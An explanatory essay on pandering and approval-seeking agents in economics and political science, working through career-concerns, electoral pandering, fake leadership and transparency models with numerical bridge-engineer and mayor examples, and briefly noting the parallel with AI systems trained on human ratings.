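# Pandering, yes-men and approval-seeking agents in human institutions

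## What is an approval-rewarded agent, and why might it mislead the one who approves?

In economics and political science, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person or a group. A mayor acts for voters, a chief executive for a board, and a doctor for a patient. The agent usually knows more about the matter at hand, which is often the reason for having one, but this also makes the agent hard to reward well. In the textbook version of the problem, which the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) sets out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the principal pays according to some measured result. Often nobody can measure the result in time, or at all, so the principal relies on her own opinion instead. Re-election, promotion, a renewed contract and a five-star rating are approval rewards because they depend on what the principal thinks of the agent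 or the work.

Suppose a mayor must decide whether to close an old bridge. She cannot judge metal fatigue, so she hires an engineer to inspect the bridge and advise her. Some months later, she decides whether to renew his contract based on how good she thinks his advice was.

The prospect of renewal may make the engineer work harder, so that he crawls under the deck instead of looking at it from the bank. This is the effort effect. Over the years, the mayor also keeps the advisers who seem able and lets the others go, which is selection. But the engineer may also shade his report toward what the mayor hopes to hear, or avoid jobs where a mistake would show, which is distortion. Because the same reward produces all three, evidence that approval makes people work harder doesn't show whether they tell the truth.

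This arrangement has recently appeared in machine learning. Developers train many AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the raters often know too little about the question to judge the answer well. How far the comparison holds is a separate question, but institutions that reward people for winning approval provide a long record of the effects.

### How the principal's opinion moves

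Bayes' rule is the standard way to model the mayor's opinion. Her belief before she sees a piece of evidence is her prior, and her belief afterwards is her posterior. To get the posterior, she multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing this evidence if that possibility were true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

Suppose she thinks the engineer is equally likely to be able or weak. An able engineer judges a bridge correctly nine times in ten, and a weak one six times in ten. This engineer turns out to be right. The prior chance that he would be able and right was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance that he would be weak and right was 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Her probability that he is able therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. If he had been wrong, it would have fallen to 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

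A mistake lowers her opinion of him much more than a success raises it, because she expects either type to succeed. But mistakes are also rarer, and the two effects cancel. Before the evidence comes in, she expects her opinion to average 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 afterward, the same as it is now.

### Holmström's career-concerns model

An agent has career concerns when he cares how his present conduct affects what others believe about his ability or loyalty. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that such concerns would often keep managers working properly without incentive pay, because future employers look at past results. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first written in 1982) turned this idea into a model and found that it holds only under narrow conditions.

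Each year's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck:

y = η + a + ε

Nobody, including the engineer, knows his talent η exactly. Everyone shares the same prior about it, a bell curve with mean m and precision h. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high h means a confident belief.) Luck, ε, comes from another bell curve, with mean zero and precision hε. Employers see his output but not his effort. They compete for him and pay him at the start of each year what they expect him to produce, which is his estimated talent plus his expected effort. He gets no bonus, and works only because a good result this year raises the estimate of his talent and therefore his later wages.

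Employers understand this as well as he does. They work out how much effort someone in his position would choose, call it a*, and subtract it from the output. The remainder, z = y − a*, is talent plus luck if he worked as expected. Their new estimate of his talent is an average of the old estimate and the new evidence, each weighted by its precision:

new estimate = (h·m + hε·z) / (h + hε)

This is Bayes' rule again, for bell curves in place of two types.

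In *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Acemoglu (2024) solves a two-year version. In the second year the engineer makes no effort because he has no future wage to influence. In the first he works until the marginal cost of effort equals β·hε/(h + hε), where β is the weight he gives to next year's money. If β is 0.9, the precisions h and hε are equal, and effort a costs him a²/2, he chooses an effort of 0.45. The efficient effort is 1, where one more unit of effort costs as much as the unit of output it yields.

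Employers therefore expect an output of 10.45 from him. If he makes no effort, his output averages 10. Employers still subtract the 0.45 they assume came from effort, which leaves 9.55, and lower their estimate of his talent to 9.775. He loses 0.225 of next year's wage, worth about 0.20 to him now, and saves only 0.10 by coasting. Raising his effort to 1 would also leave him worse off, because it costs him an extra 0.40 and brings in 0.25. So he puts in the effort employers expect, and they subtract the right amount. This is an equilibrium, a set of behaviours and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing course alone. He fools nobody but would still lose by easing off, a situation Holmström likens to a rat race.

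What happens over a longer career? With no fixed end date, the marginal cost of effort in year t equals the sum, over every later year s, of β^(s−t) · hε/h_s, where h_s is the precision of employers' beliefs at the start of year s. Every result adds to that precision, so each new one moves the estimate less. With the same numbers as before:

| Year | Weight employers give that year's result | Effort (efficient level: 1) |
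|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1/21 | 0.32 |

The young engineer works too hard and the established one too little. Retirement has nothing to do with it, since this career has no end. Employers have simply made up their minds. (The sum begins with next year's wage because employers pay in advance. Holmström's printed formula began it a year too early, as Heinsalu (2018) points out in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*. On these numbers the slip would put first-year effort at 2.56. The qualitative results survive.)

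Effort persists if talent changes over time, for example because the job keeps changing. Old results then become less informative, and employers never become certain of a worker's talent. If they always give the newest result a weight of one half, effort settles at 0.82. It reaches the efficient level only for someone who values next year's money as much as this year's, the special case in which Fama was right.

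Effort also does not decline steadily in every model. In *Career concerns with exponential learning* (2017), which uses a different learning process, effort can rise before it falls. Holmström cites as evidence one study in which younger workers seemed more productive than older ones in the same job categories, but he grants that the evidence was not especially strong.

### When effort gets in the way of selection

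In Holmström's basic model, effort does not harm selection because it simply adds to talent, so employers can subtract it and see talent as clearly as before. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows how much this result depends on effort and talent being additive. In its model, the voter sees the public services a politician delivers but not her effort or ability.

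One of their examples is an official who has to monitor a bureaucracy. An able official is on good terms with the bureaucrats and has little need to monitor them, while a weak one gains a lot from monitoring. Suppose services reach 10 under the able official and 4 under the weak one when monitoring is slack, and 12 and 10 when it is close. Close monitoring improves services but gives the voter worse evidence about whom to keep, because ordinary luck can easily hide a gap of 2. The voter can end up worse off overall. If effort and ability instead reinforce each other, as when an official designs an ambitious reform and needs the bureaucracy to work hard on it, hard work widens the gap between able and weak officials, so the voter gets both better services and better evidence.

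### Playing safe and agreeing

The effort in these models at least produces something, but in the second half of Holmström's paper, which is about risk, career concerns lead only to avoidance. A manager chooses investments for a firm. Nobody knows whether he is talented, but a talented manager's projects succeed more often, so each project's result is evidence of his talent. With the earlier figures, a success raises the chance that he is talented from 0.5 to 0.6, a failure lowers it to 0.2, and the average stays at 0.5. If his future pay follows his reputation, proposing a project gains him nothing on average and exposes him to risk. A manager who dislikes risk would rather report that he found nothing worth proposing, and the firm cannot check. If he must invest, he prefers projects whose failure he could blame on something else.

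In a harsher variant, the manager cannot prove how promising a project is, and even one who is indifferent to risk stops investing altogether. Holmström mentions opposing forces (an undervalued manager may gamble to prove himself), so the size of the effect is an empirical question. Acemoglu's notes cite work by Chevalier and Ellison suggesting that in the early 1990s younger fund managers, whose jobs were more sensitive to results, held more conventional portfolios.

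An approval-rewarded agent can distort its reports as easily as its actions. Before his academic career, Holmström worked as a planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, where he visited factories to collect data for a model that headquarters would use to guide investment. He recalls in his Nobel lecture that the factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded.

The bridge example shows why even a reasonable principal invites pandering. Suppose the mayor must decide on renewal before anyone learns the true state of the bridge. She can only compare the report with her own belief, which is that the bridge is sound with probability 0.7. An able engineer will report "sound" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and a weak one with probability 0.54. If she takes reports as honest, "sound" raises her belief that the engineer is able from 50% to 55%, and "unsound"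 lowers it to 42.5%. Even without vanity, she has reason to favor an engineer who agrees with her. Able engineers are right more often and she thinks the bridge is probably sound, so agreement is evidence of ability.

Now the engineer's readings come back bad. He knows no more about his own ability than she does, so he puts the chance that the bridge is unsound at 56%. His reputation falls to 42.5% if he tells her this and rises to 55% if he tells her the bridge is fine.

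If she will learn the truth before she decides, the honest report still leaves him at 42.5% on average, but the false one now leaves him at 37.5%, because she will probably catch him out. On these numbers, honesty is better for him only if the chance that she finds out in time, which later sections call outcome feedback or q, is above five sevenths, about 71%. Versions of this calculation underlie much of the theory of elected officials who choose popular policies and of employees who agree with their bosses.

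It helps the mayor little to know that her engineer would call any bridge sound. Employers who know how much effort to expect can subtract it and work out what they wanted to know, but the mayor can't learn anything from a report that would be the same for every bridge. She ignores it and goes back to her original estimate of 70%, even though she paid for the inspection.

Paying for measured results, the obvious alternative to rewarding approval, also distorts behavior. In a case from Holmström's lecture, managers at the American bank Wells Fargo who were under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more from the damage to its reputation.

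### Pandering and responsiveness

Pandering means choosing or saying what the principal already favours when the agent has information indicating that it is wrong. An engineer who has a bridge painted green because the mayor likes green is not pandering, since he knows no better than she does which colour she likes. But her wish to hear that the bridge is sound has no bearing on whether it is. Many questions involve both preferences and facts. The mayor and her voters should decide how much the town spends to avoid a small risk of collapse, but the engineer should tell them plainly how large that risk is. A rough test for pandering is whether the principal would still want the same thing if she knew what the agent knows.

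Political thinkers have argued for centuries over when representatives should follow voters' wishes. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774, in a speech that the University of Chicago Press reprints, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". By "industry" he meant effort, and he still respected the electors' wishes. The foreword to Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings*, a collection of his shorter works, explains that he thought their will should clearly prevail if politics were only a contest of wills. In *Federalist 71*, a 1788 essay that the Bill of Rights Institute reproduces, Alexander Hamilton argued that when people's inclinations diverge from their interests, officials should hold out long enough to give the public time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls a representative who follows constituents' preferences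 a delegate and one who follows his or her own judgement a trustee. Delegates who carry out a considered wish are doing their job, so a charge of pandering also requires that the agent knew better.

Pandering is hard to establish from outside. An engineer who knew he was one of the weak ones would, after the same bad readings, put the chance of an unsound bridge at only 39%. He would honestly answer "probably sound", which is also the mayor's answer. Showing that an adviser pandered therefore requires an independent record of what he knew when he agreed.

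## When does an elected official choose a popular policy she knows to be wrong?

The mayor who hired the engineer is in much the same position as he was, because every few years voters decide whether to keep her, and on most questions they know less than she does. Would she close the bridge if the engineer convinced her it was unsafe, but most of the town thought it was fine and wanted it open?

Whether an elected official panders depends partly on what voters doubt about her. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole assume that voters are unsure whether she shares their goals. In a 2001 model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, voters are unsure whether she is competent.

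### Officials who may not want what voters want

The Maskin–Tirole model has two periods, and in each of them someone must choose between two actions. Voters don't know which is right, but they think that one of them, the popular action, is right with probability p, which is at least one half. Officials know for certain. A congruent official, who wants what voters would want if they were fully informed, prefers the right action. A noncongruent one prefers the wrong action, perhaps as a favour to an interest group. Voters can't tell them apart and put the chance that any given official is congruent at π, also at least one half. They gain 1 from each right decision, so the most they can get is 2. (An official who always wants the opposite of what is good for the town is an odd figure, but the results survive if noncongruent officials are merely more likely to be at odds with voters.)

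An official wants to be the one who takes the action she prefers, and she also likes holding office. Her office motive, δ, is the value of staying in office relative to the value of taking her preferred action now. Suppose the preferred action is worth 1 to her, the perks of a term are worth 1.5, and she counts next term's rewards at 80%. In a second term she would take her preferred action again, because no election follows, and enjoy the perks, so δ is 0.8 × (1 + 1.5) = 2.

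Assume for now that voters learn nothing about the first decision before the election. If they make both decisions by referendum, they pick the popular action each time and can expect 2p. If they appoint an official who keeps her job whatever she does (Maskin and Tirole call her a judge), she follows her own preference each time and they can expect 2π. With p = 0.6 and π = 0.7, the referendum yields 1.2 and the judge 1.4.

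An elected official has to weigh her preferred action against her job. If δ is above 1, the job matters more. Every official then takes the popular action in the first period, whatever she knows, and does as she likes in the second. Voters get p + π, which is 1.3 here. (There is a mirror-image equilibrium in which every official takes the unpopular action to stay in office, but it collapses once even a few of them follow their convictions.)

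The figure of 1.3 is the average of 1.2 and 1.4, so with a strong office motive the election can never outperform the better of the other two systems. In the first period the official does what voters already favor, so they gain nothing from her expertise. In the second she is in effect a judge, and voters know no more about her than when they first elected her, because every official would have made the same choice in the first period. Voters should have decided both questions themselves if p is higher than π, or appointed an official who doesn't face re-election if π is higher.

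When δ is below 1, officials follow their own preferences even at the risk of losing office, and the election starts to help voters select congruent officials. A congruent official takes the popular action when it is right, and a noncongruent one takes it when it is wrong. The chance that an official is congruent and makes the popular choice is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the chance that she is noncongruent and makes it is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. By Bayes' rule, an official is congruent with probability 0.42 / 0.54, about 78%, if she made the popular choice, and 0.28 / 0.46, about 61%, if she made the unpopular one. A newcomer is congruent with probability 70%, so voters keep officials who made the popular choice and replace the rest.

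The second decision is then right with probability 0.54 × 0.778 + 0.46 × 0.7 = 0.742. Adding the 0.7 from the first period gives 1.442. The general formula is π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)]. The improvement on the judge's 1.4 is small because voters replace officials on weak evidence. In this example, 61% of the officials they dismiss were congruent and had made the right decision.

*An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon, 2014) explains why voters get stuck rewarding popular choices instead of ignoring popularity, which Woon calls a "delegate trap". As long as officials follow their convictions, making the popular choice is evidence that an official shares voters' interests, so sensible voters reward it. Once they do, all officials who care enough about office make that choice. If voters can judge officials only by the action they chose, no voting rule can get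 every official to behave as Burke wished, because an official who doesn't share voters' interests will sometimes do better by choosing wrongly.

A lottery would help in principle. Suppose δ is 2 and voters promise that an official who does the popular thing will have only a 50% chance of being kept. Officials then gain too little from pandering, so they follow their own preferences, and voters' expected payoff is 1.421. But unless something bound voters to that promise, they would always keep her, because they would now think her 78% likely to be congruent, compared with 70% for a replacement.

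The strength of the office motive also depends on the decision. If the mayor faces a question three times as important to her as the usual one, her δ for that question falls from 2 to 2/3, and she follows her convictions. Maskin and Tirole give the example of going to war. They conclude that elected officials, rather than judges, should make such decisions, although a referendum may be even better.

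Woon tested the model in a laboratory, with payoffs that made office worth more than policy. Subjects playing voters re-elected politicians more often after popular choices, but they also favored incumbents, so an unpopular choice hurt a politician's chances less than the model predicts. Most subjects playing politicians ignored the incentive to make popular choices and followed their policy interests, although they earned less on average by doing so. Half of the voters were willing to give up the power to punish politicians. Many of the others preferred to keep elections or to decide for themselves, although both arrangements paid them less. It is hard to generalize from the subjects playing politicians to real ones, because none of the subjects had spent years trying to win office.

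### When voters find out in time

Now suppose that, before they vote, voters learn with probability q whether the first decision was right. If they do, they keep an official who chose rightly and dismiss one who chose wrongly.

Suppose a congruent mayor knows that the unpopular action is right, and voters who learn nothing will keep only officials who did the popular thing. If she panders, she stays in office unless voters find out, which happens with probability q, so pandering is worth δ(1 − q) to her. If she does what is right, she gets 1 now and stays only if they find out, which is worth 1 + δq in total. She therefore panders when δ(1 − 2q) is at least 1. No official has more reason to take the unpopular action, so if she panders, they all do. With δ = 2, this happens only if q is 0.25 or less.

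Suppose voters keep any mayor they haven't caught making a mistake. A noncongruent mayor then gets δ if she chooses rightly and 1 + δ(1 − q) if she chooses wrongly, so she chooses rightly when δq exceeds 1. With δ = 2, that means q above 0.5. Above that threshold, the first decision is always right, and voters can expect 1 + π = 1.7. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because she is trying to please the better-informed voters who will judge her later. It is not pandering as defined earlier, since she does what she knows to be right for them.

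This textbook case for elections depends on officials strongly wanting to hold office. Officials with δ below 1 would follow their own preferences even if voters were certain to find out. Voters could then dismiss every noncongruent official after one term, but they would expect only 1.61.

When δq is below 1, there is also an equilibrium that Maskin and Tirole call partial pandering. Congruent officials always choose the right action. Noncongruent officials always choose the wrong action when it is popular, since its popularity helps protect them. When the right action is popular, they are torn, and choose the wrong one with probability 1/p − 1, or two-thirds when p = 0.6. At this rate, voters who don't learn whether an official chose rightly still think she is 70% likely to be congruent whichever action she took, so they have no reason to favour the popular choice.

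| Chance that voters find out in time (δ = 2) | First-period behaviour | What voters can expect |
|---|---|---|
| None | All officials take the popular action | 1.3 |
| Up to 0.25 | As above, or partial pandering | 1.3, or 1.46 to 1.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Partial pandering | 1.50 to 1.54 |
| Above 0.5 | All officials take the right action | 1.7 |

Up to 0.25, the same town could reach either equilibrium, depending on what voters and officials expect of each other. When the office motive is very strong, the possible outcomes differ even more. If δ is 4 and q is 0.3, officials might all pander or all choose the right policy.

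The figure of 1.7 depends on the model's convenient assumption that anyone who replaces the official serves only one term. Maskin and Tirole warn in a footnote that if newcomers also stand for re-election, in overlapping generations, the fully disciplined result fails even when δq exceeds 1. Something close to partial pandering takes its place, and voters keep an incumbent only if they have learned that she chose rightly. If every official chose rightly in her first term, voters would learn nothing about her goals, and they would prefer a newcomer who must face an election to an incumbent who never will again. They would dismiss everyone, so officials would have no reason to behave.

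Even so, a higher q helps voters throughout this model. Maskin and Tirole therefore favour independent auditors, such as the US General Accounting Office, and suggest that auditors shouldn't stand for election because elected auditors might pander too. The press is a less reliable source of feedback. Scott Ashworth and Shotts showed in *Does informative media commentary reduce politicians' incentives to pander?* (2010) that its commentary can make pandering worse.

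### Polling instead of inspecting

So far officials have known the right action without effort. Suppose instead that the mayor knows no more than the public unless she investigates, and that investigating lowers her payoff by 0.2, when her preferred action is worth 1. A congruent judge would investigate, because otherwise she would choose the popular action and be right only 60% of the time. Investigating raises that to 100%, which is worth 0.4 to her.

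For an elected mayor, the inspection makes a difference only in the 40% of cases where it favours the unpopular action, and acting on it then loses her the second term, which is worth δ to her. The inspection is therefore worth 0.4 × (1 − δ) to her, and she pays for it only if δ is below 0.5. A congruent mayor with δ = 0.7 would not pay for the inspection, even though she would close the bridge if she knew it was unsafe.

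An elected official who is unsure which action is popular will pay for polls if her δ is above 1, while a judge has no use for them. Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges are better suited than politicians to deciding technical questions. They also concede that the case against elections may be weaker than their model implies, because they assume that public opinion contains no information about the right answer.

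### Officials who want to look competent

In the model of Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, an official tries to show voters that her information is good, not that her goals are good. She faces the same problem as the engineer, with voters in place of the mayor, but she also has a rival candidate.

As a simple example, suppose the popular policy is right with probability 0.6. An able official always knows which policy is right. A weak official's information is correct 75% of the time, which is better than public opinion, so voters would want her to follow it. When her information favours the unpopular policy, that policy is right with probability 0.30 / 0.45, or two thirds. Voters initially think the incumbent is equally likely to be able or weak.

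If officials follow their information, able ones choose the popular policy 60% of the time and weak ones 55%. Voters therefore become more confident that an official is able when she makes the popular choice (52%) and less confident when she makes the unpopular one (47%). The policy's result affects their confidence more, if they see it in time. Success raises it to 57%, and failure lowers it to zero, since an able official is never wrong.

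Now take a weak incumbent whose information favours the unpopular policy, and let voters learn the result before the election with probability 0.6. Her best choice depends on her opponent:

| Chance that the challenger is able | When the incumbent wins | Her chance if she follows her information | Her chance if she panders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Only if voters learn she was right | 40% | 20% |
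| 50% | If voters learn she was right, or if they learn nothing and she did the popular thing | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | Unless voters learn she was wrong | 80% | 60% |

Pandering helps an incumbent only in a close race. An incumbent who is well behind needs a success, and one who is well ahead needs to avoid a failure, so both improve their chances of re-election by choosing the policy that is more likely to be right, even if it is unpopular. In a close race, voters keep an official who chose the popular policy unless they learn that she was wrong, but they keep one who chose the unpopular policy only if they learn that she was right. Ashworth and Shotts, quoted in Snyder (2011), call this an "asymmetric burden of proof". The asymmetry stops mattering here once q exceeds three quarters, which is close to the 71% at which honesty became the engineer's better choice.

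The table assumes that voters take choices at face value, but they would soon notice if weak officials always did the popular thing. Only able officials would then do anything unpopular, so an unpopular choice would signal ability. With evenly matched candidates, weak officials end up pandering in one-ninth of the cases where their information favours the unpopular policy. They then make the popular choice 60% of the time, the same rate as able officials, so voters can no longer learn anything about ability from the choice itself. Able officials do not pander, because they know that any news will vindicate them.

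Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 presidential budget proposals made between 1972 and 1999. According to Newswise's *Presidential responsiveness in election year politics*, they found that presidents followed public opinion most closely when re-election was near, and that those with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. These findings fit the table, but budget proposals don't show what a president privately believed.

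As governor of California, Earl Warren denounced a plan to make the University of California's faculty sign loyalty oaths. According to Snyder, his opponent then made an issue of Communist influence, and polls showed that the public was frightened. Seven months after denouncing the faculty oath, during his 1950 re-election campaign, Warren proposed the Levering Act, which made all state employees swear that they were not Communists. His later writings indicate that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. This is close to the evidence needed to show that he pandered, although by the time he wrote those accounts he may have had reason to remember his doubts as stronger than they had been.

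### Fake leadership

An official can also gain by choosing an unpopular policy when her own information indicates that the popular one is right. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts call this fake leadership. It can arise when voters learn the results of one policy sooner than those of the other.

Suppose the mayor is weak and trails a challenger whom voters think 55% likely to be able. Her information agrees with public opinion that the bridge is sound, and the chance that they are right is 82%. If she leaves the bridge open, it will probably stand for years whatever its condition, so voters have only a 10% chance of learning the truth before the election. If she closes it, workers will take up the deck and inspect it, which raises that chance to 60%. She wins only if voters learn that she was right. The chance of that is 8% if she leaves the bridge open and 11% if she closes it, so she closes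 it even though she believes it is sound.

Voters also limit this fake leadership. The more often weak officials choose an unpopular policy against their own information, the better an official looks for choosing the popular one. With these numbers, weak officials fake leadership in about 11% of the cases where their information favours the popular policy. An incumbent who is well ahead has the opposite reason to choose an unpopular policy. She loses only if voters learn that she was wrong, so she may choose it simply because its results will take longer to appear.

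### What if the assumptions change?

Weak officials pander in the close race because they have information of their own to suppress. Morrier (2025), in *Challenger entry and electoral accountability*, instead assumes that weak officials know no more than the public. Their honest choice is therefore the popular policy, and only able officials have reason to choose another. An unpopular policy then signals ability, and weak officials are tempted to adopt one to look able, which Morrier calls posturing. The wish to look competent can thus lead weak officials to follow public opinion or go against it, depending on how much they know.

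Morrier focuses mainly on the challenger, who runs automatically in most models. In his model, the challenger stays out if his chance of winning doesn't justify the cost of running, which gives an official a new reason to look impressive. Suppose the popular policy is right with probability 0.6 and a weak official values next term's results at 90% of this term's. If she postures by choosing the unpopular policy, she will be right 40% of the time instead of 60%, a loss of 0.2 this term. A second term is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to her, so posturing must raise her chance of staying in office by at least 37 percentage points. Suppose also that voters have a 70% chance of discovering before the election that she is weak. In a contested race, posturing can then raise her chance by at most 30 points, so it isn't worth it. If posturing keeps the challenger out, the discovery comes too late to matter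 and the gain can be as much as 100 points.

But an official whose challenger would stay out anyway has no reason to posture, so the possibility of an uncontested race can also reduce posturing. Morrier concludes that voters are sometimes better off when running for office costs more. The drawback is that without a challenger, voters can't replace an incumbent whose weakness comes to light.

Posturing can also affect when an official acts. *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation* (Gibbs and Shaver, 2026) models able politicians, who sometimes develop a well-designed policy, and weak ones, who never do. A well-designed policy may show results before the election, but it may also need longer. Able politicians act as soon as they have a well-designed policy, while weak ones sometimes push through a bad one, especially late in the term, when a lack of results is easiest to excuse. Ronald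 Reagan in 1982 and Barack Obama in 2010 both asked the public to give their programmes time, and voters who hear such an appeal can't tell whether the policy is slow or bad. In the model, policies from early in a term are better on average, and weak politicians push through fewer bad policies when good ones tend to show results quickly.

Officials in all these models fully control policy, but real officials seldom do. *The Unelected Hand?* (2024) adds unelected bureaucrats who help determine policy. If the bureaucrats have a lot of influence, voters can infer little about a politician from the policy they see, so even well-meaning politicians, who would otherwise pander to prove themselves, lose their reason to do so.

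The models also focus on an incumbent's record and leave out candidates' promises. Maskin and Tirole briefly consider binding promises. If candidates will promise anything to win, officials also pander in the second period. If candidates will promise only what they believe in, voters can infer the right action from the most common promise. With π = 0.7 and many candidates, about 70% will promise the right action, so voters should elect one of them.

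Competition between two candidates who each have private information can lead them to pander too little. In *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024), each candidate proposes a position on a scale and has an incentive to overreact to his private information. Voters would do better if both candidates moved their proposals toward what the public already believed. The reason resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth. If both candidates proposed exactly what their own information suggested, voters would elect the more extreme one because he seems to have learned more. But he wins only when his rival's information was less extreme, which suggests that his own estimate went too far.

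## Does closer observation of officials reduce pandering or increase it?

In the models so far, voters always see what an official decides, and they do better when they are also likely to learn how the decision turned out. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that voters usually benefit from seeing more of the results, but not always from seeing more of the decisions themselves.

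### Seeing the decision and seeing the result

Suppose a mayor hires a treasurer to invest the town's savings. Each year he bets on whether the stock market will rise or fall, and the two are equally likely. Neither the mayor nor the treasurer knows whether he is able or weak, and both consider the two equally likely. An able treasurer's research always detects a coming rise, but before a fall it is right only half the time. A weak treasurer's research is right half the time in either case. The treasurer cares only about how able the mayor thinks he is.

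If the mayor sees only whether the bet paid off, he does best to follow his research, which is right 62.5% of the time. Success raises her belief that he is able from 50% to 60%, and failure lowers it to 33%. (Prat's March 2005 draft has 40% for the last figure, but Bayes' rule gives 33%, and the argument is the same either way.)

Now suppose she also sees which bet he made. If she assumes he followed his research, her belief that he is able becomes:

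| | Market rises | Market falls |
|---|---|---|
| He bet on a rise | 67% | 50% |
| He bet on a fall | 0% | 50% |

Betting on a rise never makes the treasurer look worse and sometimes makes him look better, so he does it every year, regardless of his research. As a result, he is right only half the time. The mayor also learns nothing about the treasurer's ability, because able and weak treasurers all make the same bet.

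The problem arises because able treasurers are much better at detecting rises than falls. Predicting a rise is therefore better evidence of ability than predicting a fall, so no treasurer wants to predict a fall. If able treasurers also detected at least 75% of falls, the treasurer would follow his research even with the mayor watching, and seeing his bets would help her judge him. In Prat's model, the mayor should avoid seeing the decision only when one prediction is much better evidence of ability than the other.

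But she would find it hard to promise not to look. Once he has placed the bet, looking can only help her, and she learns most from it in the cases where the expectation of being watched does most damage, so secrecy has to rest on a rule. Prat notes that the US Supreme Court used a similar argument in 1974 to defend a president's right to withhold some information, reasoning that people who expect publicity may "temper candor with a concern for appearances".

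Revealing decisions is even riskier when their results come late, as with the engineer's bridge report, because only the fear of failure deters officials from conforming. Prat concludes that a decision should stay secret until its consequences are visible. Freedom-of-information rules in more than 30 countries allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, released working papers only after the government had carried out the decision.

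Prat also cites a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, which found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. This was even though professionals monitored the pension funds closely and discussed strategy with their managers, while mutual fund investors typically looked only at yearly returns. The result fits the model, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

Prat's model leaves out one drawback of secrecy. His treasurer has no friends to enrich, but a treasurer who did could steer money to them more easily in secret. Publicity doesn't always solve the problem of divided loyalties, either. In *Government transparency and policymaking*, Fox analyses a lawmaker whom voters suspect of being an ideologue, and finds that making policy choices easier to identify can have bad consequences in this case too.

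### When seeing results does harm

In Prat's model all mistakes are equally harmful. Fox and Van Weelden (2012) showed in *Costly transparency* that if one kind of mistake is much more harmful, the principal can be worse off for learning the results.

The engineer example shows how. His accuracy is the same as before (90% if able, 60% if weak), but this time he decides whether to close the bridge. The mayor thinks there is a 55% chance that it is unsound. The town loses 1 if he closes a sound bridge and 10 if he leaves an unsound one open.

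If she never learns the truth, the engineer closes every such bridge, because an able engineer would close slightly more of them than a weak one. The expected loss is 0.45. If she will learn the truth, his reputation depends only on being right, so he follows his readings. He is right 75% of the time, up from 55%, but the expected loss rises to about 1.49. Even after good readings there is a 29% chance that the bridge is unsound, and the town would rather close it than take that risk. His pandering had happened to push him toward the less harmful mistake, which is closing a sound bridge.

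### Voters who choose when to look

Even when information about results is public, someone has to spend time reading it. Devdariani and Hirsch (2023), in *Voter attention and electoral accountability*, added this effort to the model of Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, in which voters are unsure whether an official is competent. Voters see her policy without effort, then decide whether to find out if it worked. They do so only if the answer could change their vote, so they look for a failure if they plan to keep her and a success if they plan to replace her.

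As before, suppose the popular policy is right with probability 0.6 and able officials always know which policy is right. But now suppose weak officials have information that is correct only 65% of the time. Voters think the mayor is equally likely to be able or weak, and they give her challenger a 40% chance of being able. Without further news, they would therefore keep her whichever policy she chose. A right decision this term is worth $1,000 to voters, and they value one next term at 90% of that. The mayor also values right decisions, but only those she makes herself.

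If mayors follow their information, 24% of unpopular decisions turn out wrong, compared with 12% of popular ones. Voters who discovered that a decision was wrong would learn that the mayor is weak and replace her. This possibility makes checking an unpopular decision worth about $30 to them, and checking a popular one about $16. If checking costs $20, they will want to check only unpopular decisions.

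This gives a weak mayor a reason to choose the popular policy even when her information favours the unpopular one. In that case, she thinks the unpopular policy has a 55% chance of being right. If she chooses it, voters check, and she has a 55% chance of keeping her job. If she chooses the popular policy, voters don't check and she is certain to keep her job. When voters had no way of checking, her job was safe either way, so she had no reason to pander.

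As weak officials pander more, popular decisions fail more often, and voters may start checking some of those too. The equilibrium depends on the cost of checking:

| Cost of checking | What voters check | How often a weak mayor ignores information favouring the unpopular policy | Voters' gain or loss compared with being unable to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | Nothing | Never | $0 |
| $26 | 41% of unpopular decisions | 27% | −$7 |
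| $20 | All unpopular decisions and 48% of popular ones | 21% | −$3 |
| $10 | Everything | Never | +$12 |

When a check costs $26, what voters learn from it is worth exactly $26 to them, so they gain nothing from checking but still suffer from the pandering it causes. A subsidy that cut the cost from $35 to $26 would therefore leave them worse off. In this example, the same is true of a cut to any cost between about $19 and $30. Below that range, the gain from choosing better officials outweighs any pandering that remains. Voters would like to promise not to check, but if the mayor believed them and followed her information, checking an unpopular decision would be worth $30 to them and cost only $26.

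The harm arises only when weak officials are poorly informed. If their information were correct 75% of the time, as in the earlier example of this kind of election, they would lose too much by ignoring it, and voters would never be worse off for being able to check.

Checking can reduce pandering in a close race. Voters would dismiss the mayor for an unpopular decision unless they learned that it was right, so their attention gives her a chance to be, in the words of Devdariani and Hirsch, "caught in the act of being good". Voters in these races also usually scrutinize unpopular decisions more than popular ones. An able official who makes an unpopular decision is always right, so voters who check have a good chance of discovering that she is able, whereas a weak official who panders may be right by luck and go undetected.

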